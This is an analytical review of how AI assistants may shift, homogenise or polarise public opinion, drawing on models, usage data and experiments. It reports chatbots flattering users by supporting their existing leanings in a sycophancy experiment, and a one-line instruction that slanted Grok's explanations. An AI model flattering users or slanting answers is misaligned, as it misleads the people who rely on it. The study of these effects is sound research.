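If users instead pick an assistant at random and stay with it, the average opinion doesn't change, but the two sets of users grow apart. If they choose an assistant by politics, the two political camps can also grow apart. The table shows two camps of equal size with private views of 0.7 and 0.3, whose members follow an assistant as often as they return to their own views (a = c).

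| Situation | First camp | Second camp | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One neutral assistant, p = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two opposed assistants, chosen at random each time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two opposed assistants, chosen by politics | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

A neutral assistant halves the distance between the camps, while partisan ones nearly double it. In general,

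distance between camps = (a × distance between the answers they hear + c × distance between their private views) / (a + c)

The camps therefore move apart only if the answers they receive differ by more than their private views, which differ by 0.4 here. Suppose some members of each camp switch to an assistant that always takes their side, while the rest stay with a neutral one. At least 40 percent have to switch before the camps end up further apart than with no assistant. If only 10 percent switch, the distance is 0.25, slightly more than if everyone had stayed with the neutral assistant.

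Mirroring, as by GPT-5.5 on abortion, also gives the camps different answers, without anyone having to switch.

### How concentrated the market is

The size of ChatGPT's lead depends on the measure. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing ChatGPT with 46.4 percent of active users, Gemini with 27.7 percent and Claude with 10.3 percent. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81 percent of visits to six chatbots in September.

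Both figures could be right if ChatGPT's users open it much more often than other assistants' users open theirs. Sessions are probably the better guide to influence, which depends on how often people consult an assistant. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two random users, or two random sessions, involve the same assistant. This chance is about 30 percent for active users, as it would be with about three equally popular assistants. For sessions it is at least 66 percent, which corresponds to about one and a half.

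The chatbot market is becoming less concentrated. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in 2026, according to data from the analytics company Apptopia in Fortune (2026). Its share of referrals from chatbots to other websites fell from 84.21 percent to 76.85 percent in the year to April 2026, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026).

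### How different the assistants are

A more competitive market makes little difference if rival assistants give the same answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies edited posts in similar directions, and they suggest that this may be because the companies train them on largely the same internet text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, where one might expect more variety.

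Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test of seven chatbots, including two from conservative social media companies. The researchers gave each chatbot two political quizzes and asked every question three times. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. The mainstream chatbots that did answer still leaned left, and the researchers found no sign that most of them had adapted to the Trump administration.

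The exceptions show how hard it can be to give a chatbot consistent politics:

- **Grok** had moved to the right on one quiz since an earlier test, but the other quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".
- **Arya**, from the social network Gab, was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, but it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions.
- **Truth Search**, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited mostly conservative outlets but still came out left of centre on both quizzes.

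These quizzes are a crude measure, as the Brookings researchers acknowledge, because people rarely ask chatbots to choose from a list of political statements. Still, the results suggest that a company that wants a partisan assistant has to change the model, not just the sources it cites.

### One instruction in Grok

The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok adds background to another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. They used the instructions that X had published and asked Grok to explain each post five times. Each explanation contained three claims, and another language model classified all 1,170 claims by the side they supported.

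When a post favoured abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. Grok tended to support whichever post it was explaining, but did so more often when the post opposed abortion. The study's statistical model estimates this difference at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

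They then removed each of X's four guidelines for Grok in turn. One was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions). Without that guideline, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers tested Grok on 78 old posts about one subject, through xAI's developer interface and not on X itself. But they compared the same posts with and without the guideline, which is good evidence that the guideline caused most of the slant. A company can therefore change its assistant's slant with one sentence, so users cannot count on assistants being similar.

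Companies also make such changes deliberately. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead.

### Do users sort themselves by politics?

There is little sign that the general public chooses assistants by political leaning. EMI Research Solutions, a market-research company, found that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the main chatbots ranked in the same order regardless of people's politics. The ranking can hide differences among the less popular chatbots, but if the most popular one has similar support in both parties, most people haven't sorted themselves by party.

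Sorting by party is stronger among people who work in politics. In a survey of campaign professionals, reported in Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and Grok's users were almost all Republicans. Campaign staff choose tools for their work and are more partisan than most voters, so the survey is weak evidence about the public. The split could be an early sign of wider sorting, or it could remain peculiar to the profession.

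Grok has too few users to drive the camps' opinions apart, even if all of them were on one side. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults said they had ever used Grok. Ipsos (2026) found that 5 percent had used it in the past week. In the earlier example, 40 percent of each camp had to switch to a fully partisan assistant for that to happen, and Grok is not fully partisan.

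However, habits can change quickly. Statcounter notes that Claude's share jumped in March 2026 during a wave of departures from ChatGPT known as "QuitGPT", but the jump had faded by April.

Sorting can also occur without a partisan assistant, if one party's supporters consult assistants much more often than the other's. Even a neutral assistant would then influence mainly those supporters. Axios (2026) reports that 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. In the example with camps at 0.7 and 0.3, if only the first camp used a neutral assistant, its leaning would fall to 0.6 and the average would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

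For now, most Americans seem closer to the case of one assistant with an averaged p than to the case of two opposed ones.

### An assistant that follows its users

A committed source never changes, but companies train new versions of their assistants partly on text that people write and on how users react to earlier answers. To include this in the model, let the assistant close a fraction g of the gap between its answer and its users' average opinion in each round. If q is now the average of users' private views, then

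average change in x = a(p − x) + c(q − x)

average change in p = g(x − p)

In the steady state, the assistant's answer no longer changes, so p must equal x. The assistant then has no pull on the average, and the only term left in the first equation is c(q − x), which is zero when x = q. If users sometimes return to their private views and all have the same a and c, both the assistant's answer and the average opinion end at the average private view, wherever the assistant started.

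The assistant's original slant can take a long time to fade. Suppose private views are evenly balanced, half of the users start at "yes", and the assistant starts with p = 1. With a = c = 0.05 and g = 0.01, the share at "yes" rises to about 71 percent in the first 30 rounds. It then falls back, and its distance from 50 percent halves about every 146 rounds. An election held in the meantime would still reflect the original slant.

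The spread of leanings doesn't recover. An isolated user ends with a leaning of

(aq + cqᵢ) / (a + c)

Each user's private view qᵢ has the same weight as with an assistant that never changes, so the spread of users' opinions narrows by the same amount. Even an assistant that perfectly represents its users' average opinion pulls each of them toward that average.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, prove a similar result for writing style. They assume that writers partly return to their own preferred styles and that a shared language model learns from what they write. When all writers conform to the language model to the same degree, its learning changes the style they converge toward but not how far apart their styles remain.

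They also consider personal assistants that learn partly from their own user and partly from everybody. These preserve more variety than a shared assistant does. When this model is applied to leanings with a = c, an assistant that takes half of its feedback from its own user narrows the spread by a third, compared with half for a shared assistant. If it learns only from its own user, the spread eventually returns to what it was without an assistant.

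### Whose opinions the assistant learns

If some people supply more of the training data than others, the assistant settles at an average that gives them more weight. For example, if two equal camps are at 0.7 and 0.3 and the first supplies 80 percent of the data, the assistant settles at 0.62. With a = c, the average opinion of its isolated users then settles at 0.56 instead of 0.50.

Users who rely on the assistant heavily also have less influence on it, because much of what they tell it repeats what it told them. This follows from a formula that Thejaswi and colleagues derive for writing style. Suppose both camps supply equal amounts of data, but the 0.7 camp follows the assistant once for every four times it returns to its private views, while the 0.3 camp follows it four times for every return. The assistant and its users' average opinion both settle at 0.62, so the assistant matches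 that average even though it has moved it 12 points, from 0.5, toward the camp that uses it less.

If nobody has a private view to return to, c is zero and the starting points matter permanently. The assistant and its users meet at

(gx₀ + ap₀) / (a + g)

where x₀ and p₀ are the users' and the assistant's starting positions. Whichever changes more slowly has more influence on where they meet. With users at 0.3, an assistant at 0.9 and a = 0.05, they meet at 0.8 if g is 0.01 and at about 0.35 if g is 0.5. All isolated users end with this same leaning.

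In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a model of this type in which people try to learn a fact. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and then hears only from other people and an AI system that averages their beliefs. Everyone ends with the same belief, and the researchers examine how close it is to the average of the original evidence.

In one model of an AI system that learns from its users, slow updating is safer. When a population has a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group, the majority's beliefs already count for too much. A system that updates quickly learns these distorted beliefs and feeds them back to its users. Above a certain speed, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves learning across the range of populations considered. Giving the minority more weight helps when the groups are moderately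 separate, but when they are very separate it can distort beliefs in the other direction.

Slow updating helps in this model because the AI system starts with no opinion and draws its first answer from the people's original evidence. If an assistant starts with a slant from its developer, slow updating preserves that slant instead.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones, each learning from people who know about a particular topic. In their model, the local systems always improve learning, and replacing them with a global system worsens learning on at least one topic. Several assistants that draw on different knowledge could therefore be useful in a way that several trained on the same text would not.

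### When the assistant favours the majority

So far the assistant has reported users' opinions in proportion. If it exaggerates the more common opinion, a small lead can grow. Suppose it draws two users at random, gives their answer if they agree, and draws again if they don't. The probability of "yes" is then

p = x² / [x² + (1 − x)²]

When 60 percent of users hold "yes", the assistant gives that answer 69 percent of the time. If private views are evenly balanced and users return to them at least as often as they follow the assistant, any lead eventually disappears. But if a is greater than c, even the smallest lead grows until the majority's share is

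1/2 + (1/2)√[(a − c)/(a + c)]

If users follow the assistant twice as often as they return to their private views, the final majority is 79 percent. A population that began with 51 percent at "yes" would end with 79 percent at "yes", while one that began with 49 percent at "yes" would end with 79 percent at "no". The two populations would have the same private views, so a small chance difference at the start would have decided which opinion prevailed.

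Real assistants do favour some material over the rest. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that models' answers are less varied than the text they learned from. The main cause appears to be post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. But less variety doesn't prove that the majority's opinion is the one that survives. On a contested question, a developer's rules could make the assistant's answers more uniform by having it decline to take sides.

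### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The best-known study of this feedback, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), argues that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again, until a population is stuck with a false belief. It supports this with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations.

In their model, users estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a tax, without talking to each other. In every round, each user receives new evidence with random error and reports an overall belief to the assistant. The assistant combines these beliefs and sends the result to everyone.

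An assistant that learns from its users can lead to double counting. Suppose Ana tells the assistant what she thinks, and its answer partly reflects her own opinion. She takes that answer as independent support, becomes more certain, and reports her belief with more certainty, which makes the assistant's answers more certain too.

Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives to a user's stated certainty, and λ₂ the weight users give to the assistant's. With N − 1 users, each trip from users to assistant and back multiplies the old evidence by

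(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is less than 1, the old evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is greater than 1, the old evidence grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon has almost no effect. The population then settles on the wrong value. With 100 users, the number equals 1 when both weights are 0.1. When both are 0.12, the old evidence counts 38 times as much after ten round trips.

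With millions of users, the condition for lock-in looks very easy to meet, unless the assistant gives each user's opinion less weight as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people do this as a group grows, and an assistant might do the same. If it divides a fixed total weight of 1 among all its users, lock-in requires λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning that users trust the assistant more than themselves.

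The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error in the final belief. Early errors largely cancel when there are many users. For 100 users at 1.1, just above the threshold, the equations imply that the population's final error is typically about 2 percent of the error in a single piece of evidence. Lock-in would do more harm if the early evidence were biased in one direction or if the truth later changed.

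With this feedback, private evidence counts for less and less as people grow more confident, unlike in the model with a, b and c, where users always return to their private views with the same probability. Which model is more realistic depends on whether someone who has heard the same answer a hundred times still gives new experience as much weight as before.

### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people and an authority they consulted, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play them all. The people started with opinions from Reddit on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all their statements and issued a summary, and the people revised their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

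On all four subjects, the opinions converged to near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as a failure for not retiring, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and were tightly clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

Convergence was to be expected, since the simulated people received no new evidence and had no lasting private view to return to. The shift to an extreme needs another explanation, because an authority that only averaged opinions would have left the average near 0.5. Qiu and colleagues point out that language models favour popular beliefs, which could make a small lead grow. Another possibility is that the model already leaned towards one view of Ginsburg. The simulation can't separate these two explanations because the same model played every role.

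### What happened when ChatGPT changed

To look for the same process among real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related subjects, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

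They expected diversity to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, which had been trained on more recent human data.

| Test | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend at three version switches | Downward each time |
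| The same change within the most active 1 percent of users | Downward, but not statistically significant |

Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. At the last of the three switches, only two of the six measures turned clearly downward, and one pointed upward. For the most active users, all six pointed downward, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may have risen in some cases because people learned to use the models for more things. They also consider whether users moved specialised work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts. They call their evidence early-stage and don't claim to know why diversity fell after the switches.

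These results don't establish the hypothesis, for at least two reasons. First, the measure tracks which subjects people bring up, not what they think about them. Two users who both ask about abortion count as similar even if they disagree completely, and a user who moves from gardening to politics may change the score without changing any opinion. Second, a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. For example, it may be better at certain tasks and so attract different questions. Without a new version that had not learned from users for comparison, the data can't show that feedback caused the change.

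The choice of website is another weakness. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares a larger version of WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, finds marked differences between the two groups of users, and warns that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. It also finds that individuals mostly keep their habits while the population changes, so a trend in the total may partly reflect a change in who is using the site. Qiu and colleagues' results for individual users therefore deserve more weight, although they are also their weakest results.

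*Adopt ≠ Adapt* doesn't test the lock-in hypothesis, and there seems to be no direct replication of the WildChat results. Qiu and colleagues propose experiments that would give a clearer answer. An AI company could randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot and follow them over time. Researchers outside the companies could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some of them. To isolate the effect of feedback, a company would need two versions that differed only in whether they had learned from recent users, and it would have to ask users their opinions as well as record what they talked about.

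## Have users' opinions become more alike, and would that be harmful?

Few researchers have checked whether people who consult the same AI end up with more similar opinions, because most persuasion experiments report only how far the average opinion moved. Two large randomised experiments did compare how far apart people were. They found that a short conversation with an AI brought people's economic decisions closer together but didn't narrow their political differences. No survey seems to have followed heavy and light users over time and compared the spread of opinion in the two groups.

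### Two experiments with different results

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty. Most of the decisions came from economics, such as how much to invest in a fund or share with a stranger. One asked about a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10 percent inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

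Without the chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. That is a large effect for three minutes with a chatbot, but participants had first seen these decisions moments earlier and had little reason to defend their first thoughts.

The gap shrank even though 62 percent of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, that share rose to 77 percent and the gap barely shrank, but it didn't widen. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

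Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the answer. The gap shrank more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. It also shrank more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may be better at discounting the flattery.

The gap between the two sides accounts for only part of the spread in decisions, because people who lean the same way also differ from one another. If half of the participants lean each way and the differences within each side stay the same, narrowing the gap by a fifth reduces the standard deviation of all decisions by about 5 percent.

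Hewitt and colleagues measured the whole spread of opinions in their experiment on 65 policy proposals and compared the change with the change in the earlier deliberative polls.

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | After talking to an AI | After deliberating with people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | +0.10 to +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Distance between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |

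The increase in the standard deviation is not clearly due to the AI, because the difference from the control group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The result is weak evidence of divergence and gives no sign of convergence.

A control group matters because the spread of opinion can change even when people only answer the same questions twice. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines a 2022 deliberation with 71 questions. In the control group, the variance of opinion fell slightly on nearly every question. Among people who deliberated, it fell on 61 percent of the questions and rose on 39 percent, so an average over many questions can hide convergence on some and divergence on others.

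The topics probably explain much of the difference between the two AI experiments. A fact can settle how to divide a made-up budget, but people asked about taxes often already have a firm opinion and a party allegiance. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may confirm people's views more on topics tied to their identity. Both experiments also measured opinions right after a single conversation on a topic, so neither shows what months of use would do.

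A shared answer can also make people both more alike and more certain. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that the share of participants who agreed with the AI rose by 16.7 percentage points after they saw its answer to a fact-checking question, and by 15.2 points on matters of opinion. If agreement with one shared answer rose from 60 to 76 percent, two random users who decide independently would agree with each other 64 percent of the time instead of 52. On the fact-checking questions, participants' beliefs also moved toward the ends of the scale. This would count as polarisation on a measure of extremity, although more people were on the same side.

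### AI that researchers designed to reduce polarisation

Some experiments show more convergence, but they used an AI built to produce it. Walter (2025) reports in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* that a persuasive chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points and the effect lasted a month. In *Beyond argumentation*, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position. This moderated extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health more than reflective writing did.

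Arguing for one's own side may make its weaknesses more visible. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their existing opinion with an AI partner moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who did a similar task without AI.

Private use of an AI can also affect later conversations between people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group before and after a discussion. The distance shrank by 0.56 points in groups whose members had first reflected with an AI's guidance, and by 0.45 and 0.37 in two comparison conditions. The reflection had not pushed people toward one answer, so the AI may have helped them listen to each other without acting as a committed source.

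These experiments show that AI can bring people's opinions closer together, but not that ordinary assistants do so, since few people ask ChatGPT to question them about their reasons for opposing gun control.

### Evidence over time

In the best data on change over time, political comments became more polarized. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* compares millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal authors' comments became more liberal, and conservative authors' comments became more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side.

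Most of the shift came from people who commented rarely, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This softened disagreement in replies to the other side and strengthened agreement in replies to the commenter's own side, and the second effect was larger.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* followed 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that opened before ChatGPT's release and closed after it. After accounting for new information, it found that the site's combined forecasts did not move measurably toward those of three AI models. However, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. It also compared the site's combined forecast for each question, not individuals' forecasts, so it couldn't show whether forecasters had come to agree more.

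Neither these studies nor Qiu and colleagues' usage data include individual users' own reports of what they believed. The evidence over time therefore doesn't show whether assistants have made the public's opinions more alike.

### More uniform writing and ideas

There is much more evidence about what people write. In the best-known overview, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that language models standardise how people write, see the world and reason, because the models favour common patterns and because so many people use the same few models. They also expect a feedback loop, as text written with AI becomes training data for later models.

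The article's evidence is clearest for language. When language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, research abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to infer the writers' age, personality or political affiliation. The article is an opinion piece that draws on selected research, not a systematic review, so we can't tell from it how often studies look for homogenisation and fail to find it.

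Some do fail to find it, or find it only under certain conditions:

- Essays became more alike in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. They did not when people used GPT-3, which lacked that training.
- In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), comments that people wrote with AI overlapped no more than comments they wrote alone.
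- *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that seeing an AI's ideas did not make a group's ideas more alike at the time. But people who had seen its strategies for finding ideas went on to produce more similar ones after the AI was gone.

People's stated opinions are probably more alike when they leave more of the work to AI. On Habermolt, a platform where AI agents can join discussions for their users, agents sometimes write an opinion from what they remember about the user and sometimes interview the user first. *Habermolt* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.745 between opinions written from memory and 0.649 between those based on an interview, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened identically. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, so asking the user seems to help more than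 storing more information.

AI may also make everyday choices more conventional. Sandra Matz, a professor at Columbia Business School, told CBS News (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*) that a language model asked to suggest a film or a paint colour gives the most likely answer. But people can make the same choice for different reasons, and choosing the same paint is weak evidence that they share political views.

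### Does uniform text mean uniform belief?

Two people can write almost the same sentences without agreeing, for instance if one accepts an AI's cautious wording to save time, or share a belief but express it in completely different styles. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

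AI help sometimes changes the meaning of people's writing too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) asked people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no AI. The paper concludes that the AI's essays failed to convey what their writers thought. But working with the AI may have made the writers themselves more neutral, and comparing the essays alone can't rule that out.

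Writing with an AI can change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what those people wrote and their answers to a later survey. More recent research in Science Advances, reported in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, found that AI suggestions can influence even people who ignore them.

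These experiments link text to people's beliefs but do not show that opinions become more alike. Jakesch and colleagues used two assistants with opposite slants, which would push people apart if each reached half the population. If everyone used the same slanted assistant, the model with a and c predicts that their opinions would become more alike, but the experiment did not test this.

### A study that could settle the matter

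A decisive study would randomly assign people to use no assistant, one shared assistant or one of several assistants that disagree. In each group, some participants would discuss the questions with each other and others would not. The researchers would measure the average opinion and the spread of opinions.

The table shows the spread of leanings that the model predicts for two equal camps with private views of 0.2 and 0.8. Without contact, users follow their assistant half the time and return to their private views half the time. With contact, they copy peers half the time, follow their assistant a quarter of the time and return to their private views a quarter of the time. For people without an assistant, its share is divided among their other influences in proportion to those influences' existing shares.

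| What participants receive | No contact | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The same assistant for everyone | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| One of two opposed assistants (p = 0.9 or 0.1), assigned at random | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the last row, two opposed assistants narrow the spread of opinions among isolated people, because half of each camp gets an assistant that opposes their private view and pulls them toward the middle. Among people who talk to each other, the assistants widen the spread, because they partly replace conversation that had already brought opinions together. The study therefore needs both kinds of participant, since studying only isolated users could give the wrong answer about a society in which people talk.

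Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compared no AI, one assistant and a pair of specialised assistants, and measured how varied people's ideas were. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) gave live discussion groups different kinds of AI help with their messages. Only 6.4 percent of its participants changed their stance during four three-minute rounds, so a study of opinions would have to run much longer.

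The study would also have to be large. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve and each group answers once, detecting a 5 percent narrowing with 80 percent probability takes about 3,000 people per group. Detecting a 2 percent narrowing, which is plausible for people who rarely ask the AI about a subject, takes nearly 20,000. Asking the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but it would rise if participants talked to each other, because their answers would no longer be independent.

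Participants should be free to choose when to consult the assistant and should give their opinions privately. The researchers would also need to repeat the questions, since someone whose answers vary slightly each time could otherwise seem to have an unusual opinion.

### When agreement is an improvement

If an assistant convinces people of a well-supported fact, their opinions become more alike because some of them have learned something. Preserving their disagreement for its own sake would preserve mistakes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the chatbot improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

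A similar argument applies to politics. Burn-Murdoch says chatbots nudge people toward "more moderate and expert-aligned stances". If hardliners on both sides moved that way, parties might find it easier to compromise and voters might see less at stake in losing an election.

But a moderate opinion isn't necessarily a better one. Abolishing slavery was once an extreme position, and an assistant that drew everyone toward the middle would have reduced support for abolition. Experts can predict the likely effects of a tax, but their expertise can't settle how much inequality a country should accept.

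Political hostility can also fall without people's opinions becoming more alike, and convergence isn't clearly the best way to reduce it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people felt warmer toward the opposing party after talking to a chatbot that represented it but agreed with them, though their own opinions on the issues barely changed. The Reddit comments also became less hostile while they moved further apart.

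### What is lost when opinions become more alike

Sourati and colleagues base their case for variety on John Stuart Mill, who argued that people understand a subject only by hearing every kind of opinion about it. A minority view may turn out to be right, or may become useful if conditions change. Yalda Daryani, who studies the cultural effects of AI, adds in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* that languages, traditions and ways of thinking cannot be recovered once they disappear.

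The best reply is that Mill's argument is about hearing different opinions, which an assistant makes easier. Someone in a town where everybody votes the same way can ask an assistant for the other side's best arguments at any time. Each person could hear more opinions than before, even if the population as a whole held fewer. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that some standardisation also helps people understand each other.

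This reply works only if the assistant represents other people's views well. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which language models asked to speak as members of particular groups produced stereotypes. When one model was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its answer began with a remark about being unable to see the border. A reader who learned about a minority opinion only from such an answer would not have heard what Mill had in mind. People who hold the opinion can also correct a bad account of it, so the problem would be worse if no one held it any more.

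### Shared errors

Averaging many people's judgements works well because their errors partly cancel. If an assistant gives everyone the same error, that error stays in the average however many people take part.

Suppose n people estimate something, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

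For m independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would do equally well:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation (r) | 10 people count as | 1,000 people count as | 1 million people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

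If the correlation r between people's opinions is 0.1, 1,000 people provide about as much information as ten independent people. Adding another 999,000 makes almost no difference, because the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed 1/r.

Using several assistants may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three models together count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models with that correlation.

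As with majority decisions, an assistant can make a group's average estimate less accurate even while making every member more accurate. If it halves the variance of each person's error but raises the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.25, the variance of the error in the average of 1,000 people's estimates rises by about a quarter.

The main objection is that people without AI aren't independent either. They read the same newspapers and make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which means that even a very large crowd counts as only three to ten independent people. An assistant does harm only if it makes shared errors worse, and it could instead correct them.

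*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports that an AI's help with cancer diagnosis lowered a score for participants' shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7. Participants were also more accurate individually, and combining their judgements helped more than it did without AI, probably because the AI corrected mistakes that many people make and left mostly errors peculiar to one person. However, that AI was a specialised predictive tool, and an assistant answering a disputed economic question may make the same mistakes as its users.

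Data from a forecasting tournament suggest that people who share a source of answers may also share more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. The shared forecasts may not be the cause, because teams may have formed among people who already thought alike, but the results are consistent with a common source of answers being riskier than a common method.

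The danger also depends on how people use their judgements. If a thousand patients each decide on their own treatment, fewer individual errors mean fewer bad decisions on average, although the remaining errors may all happen at once. If a thousand forecasters combine their estimates, correlation between their errors matters much more. They can limit it by writing down their own estimates before anyone consults the assistant and recording any revisions separately. This preserves the group's independent judgements and still lets it test whether the assistant's advice improves them.
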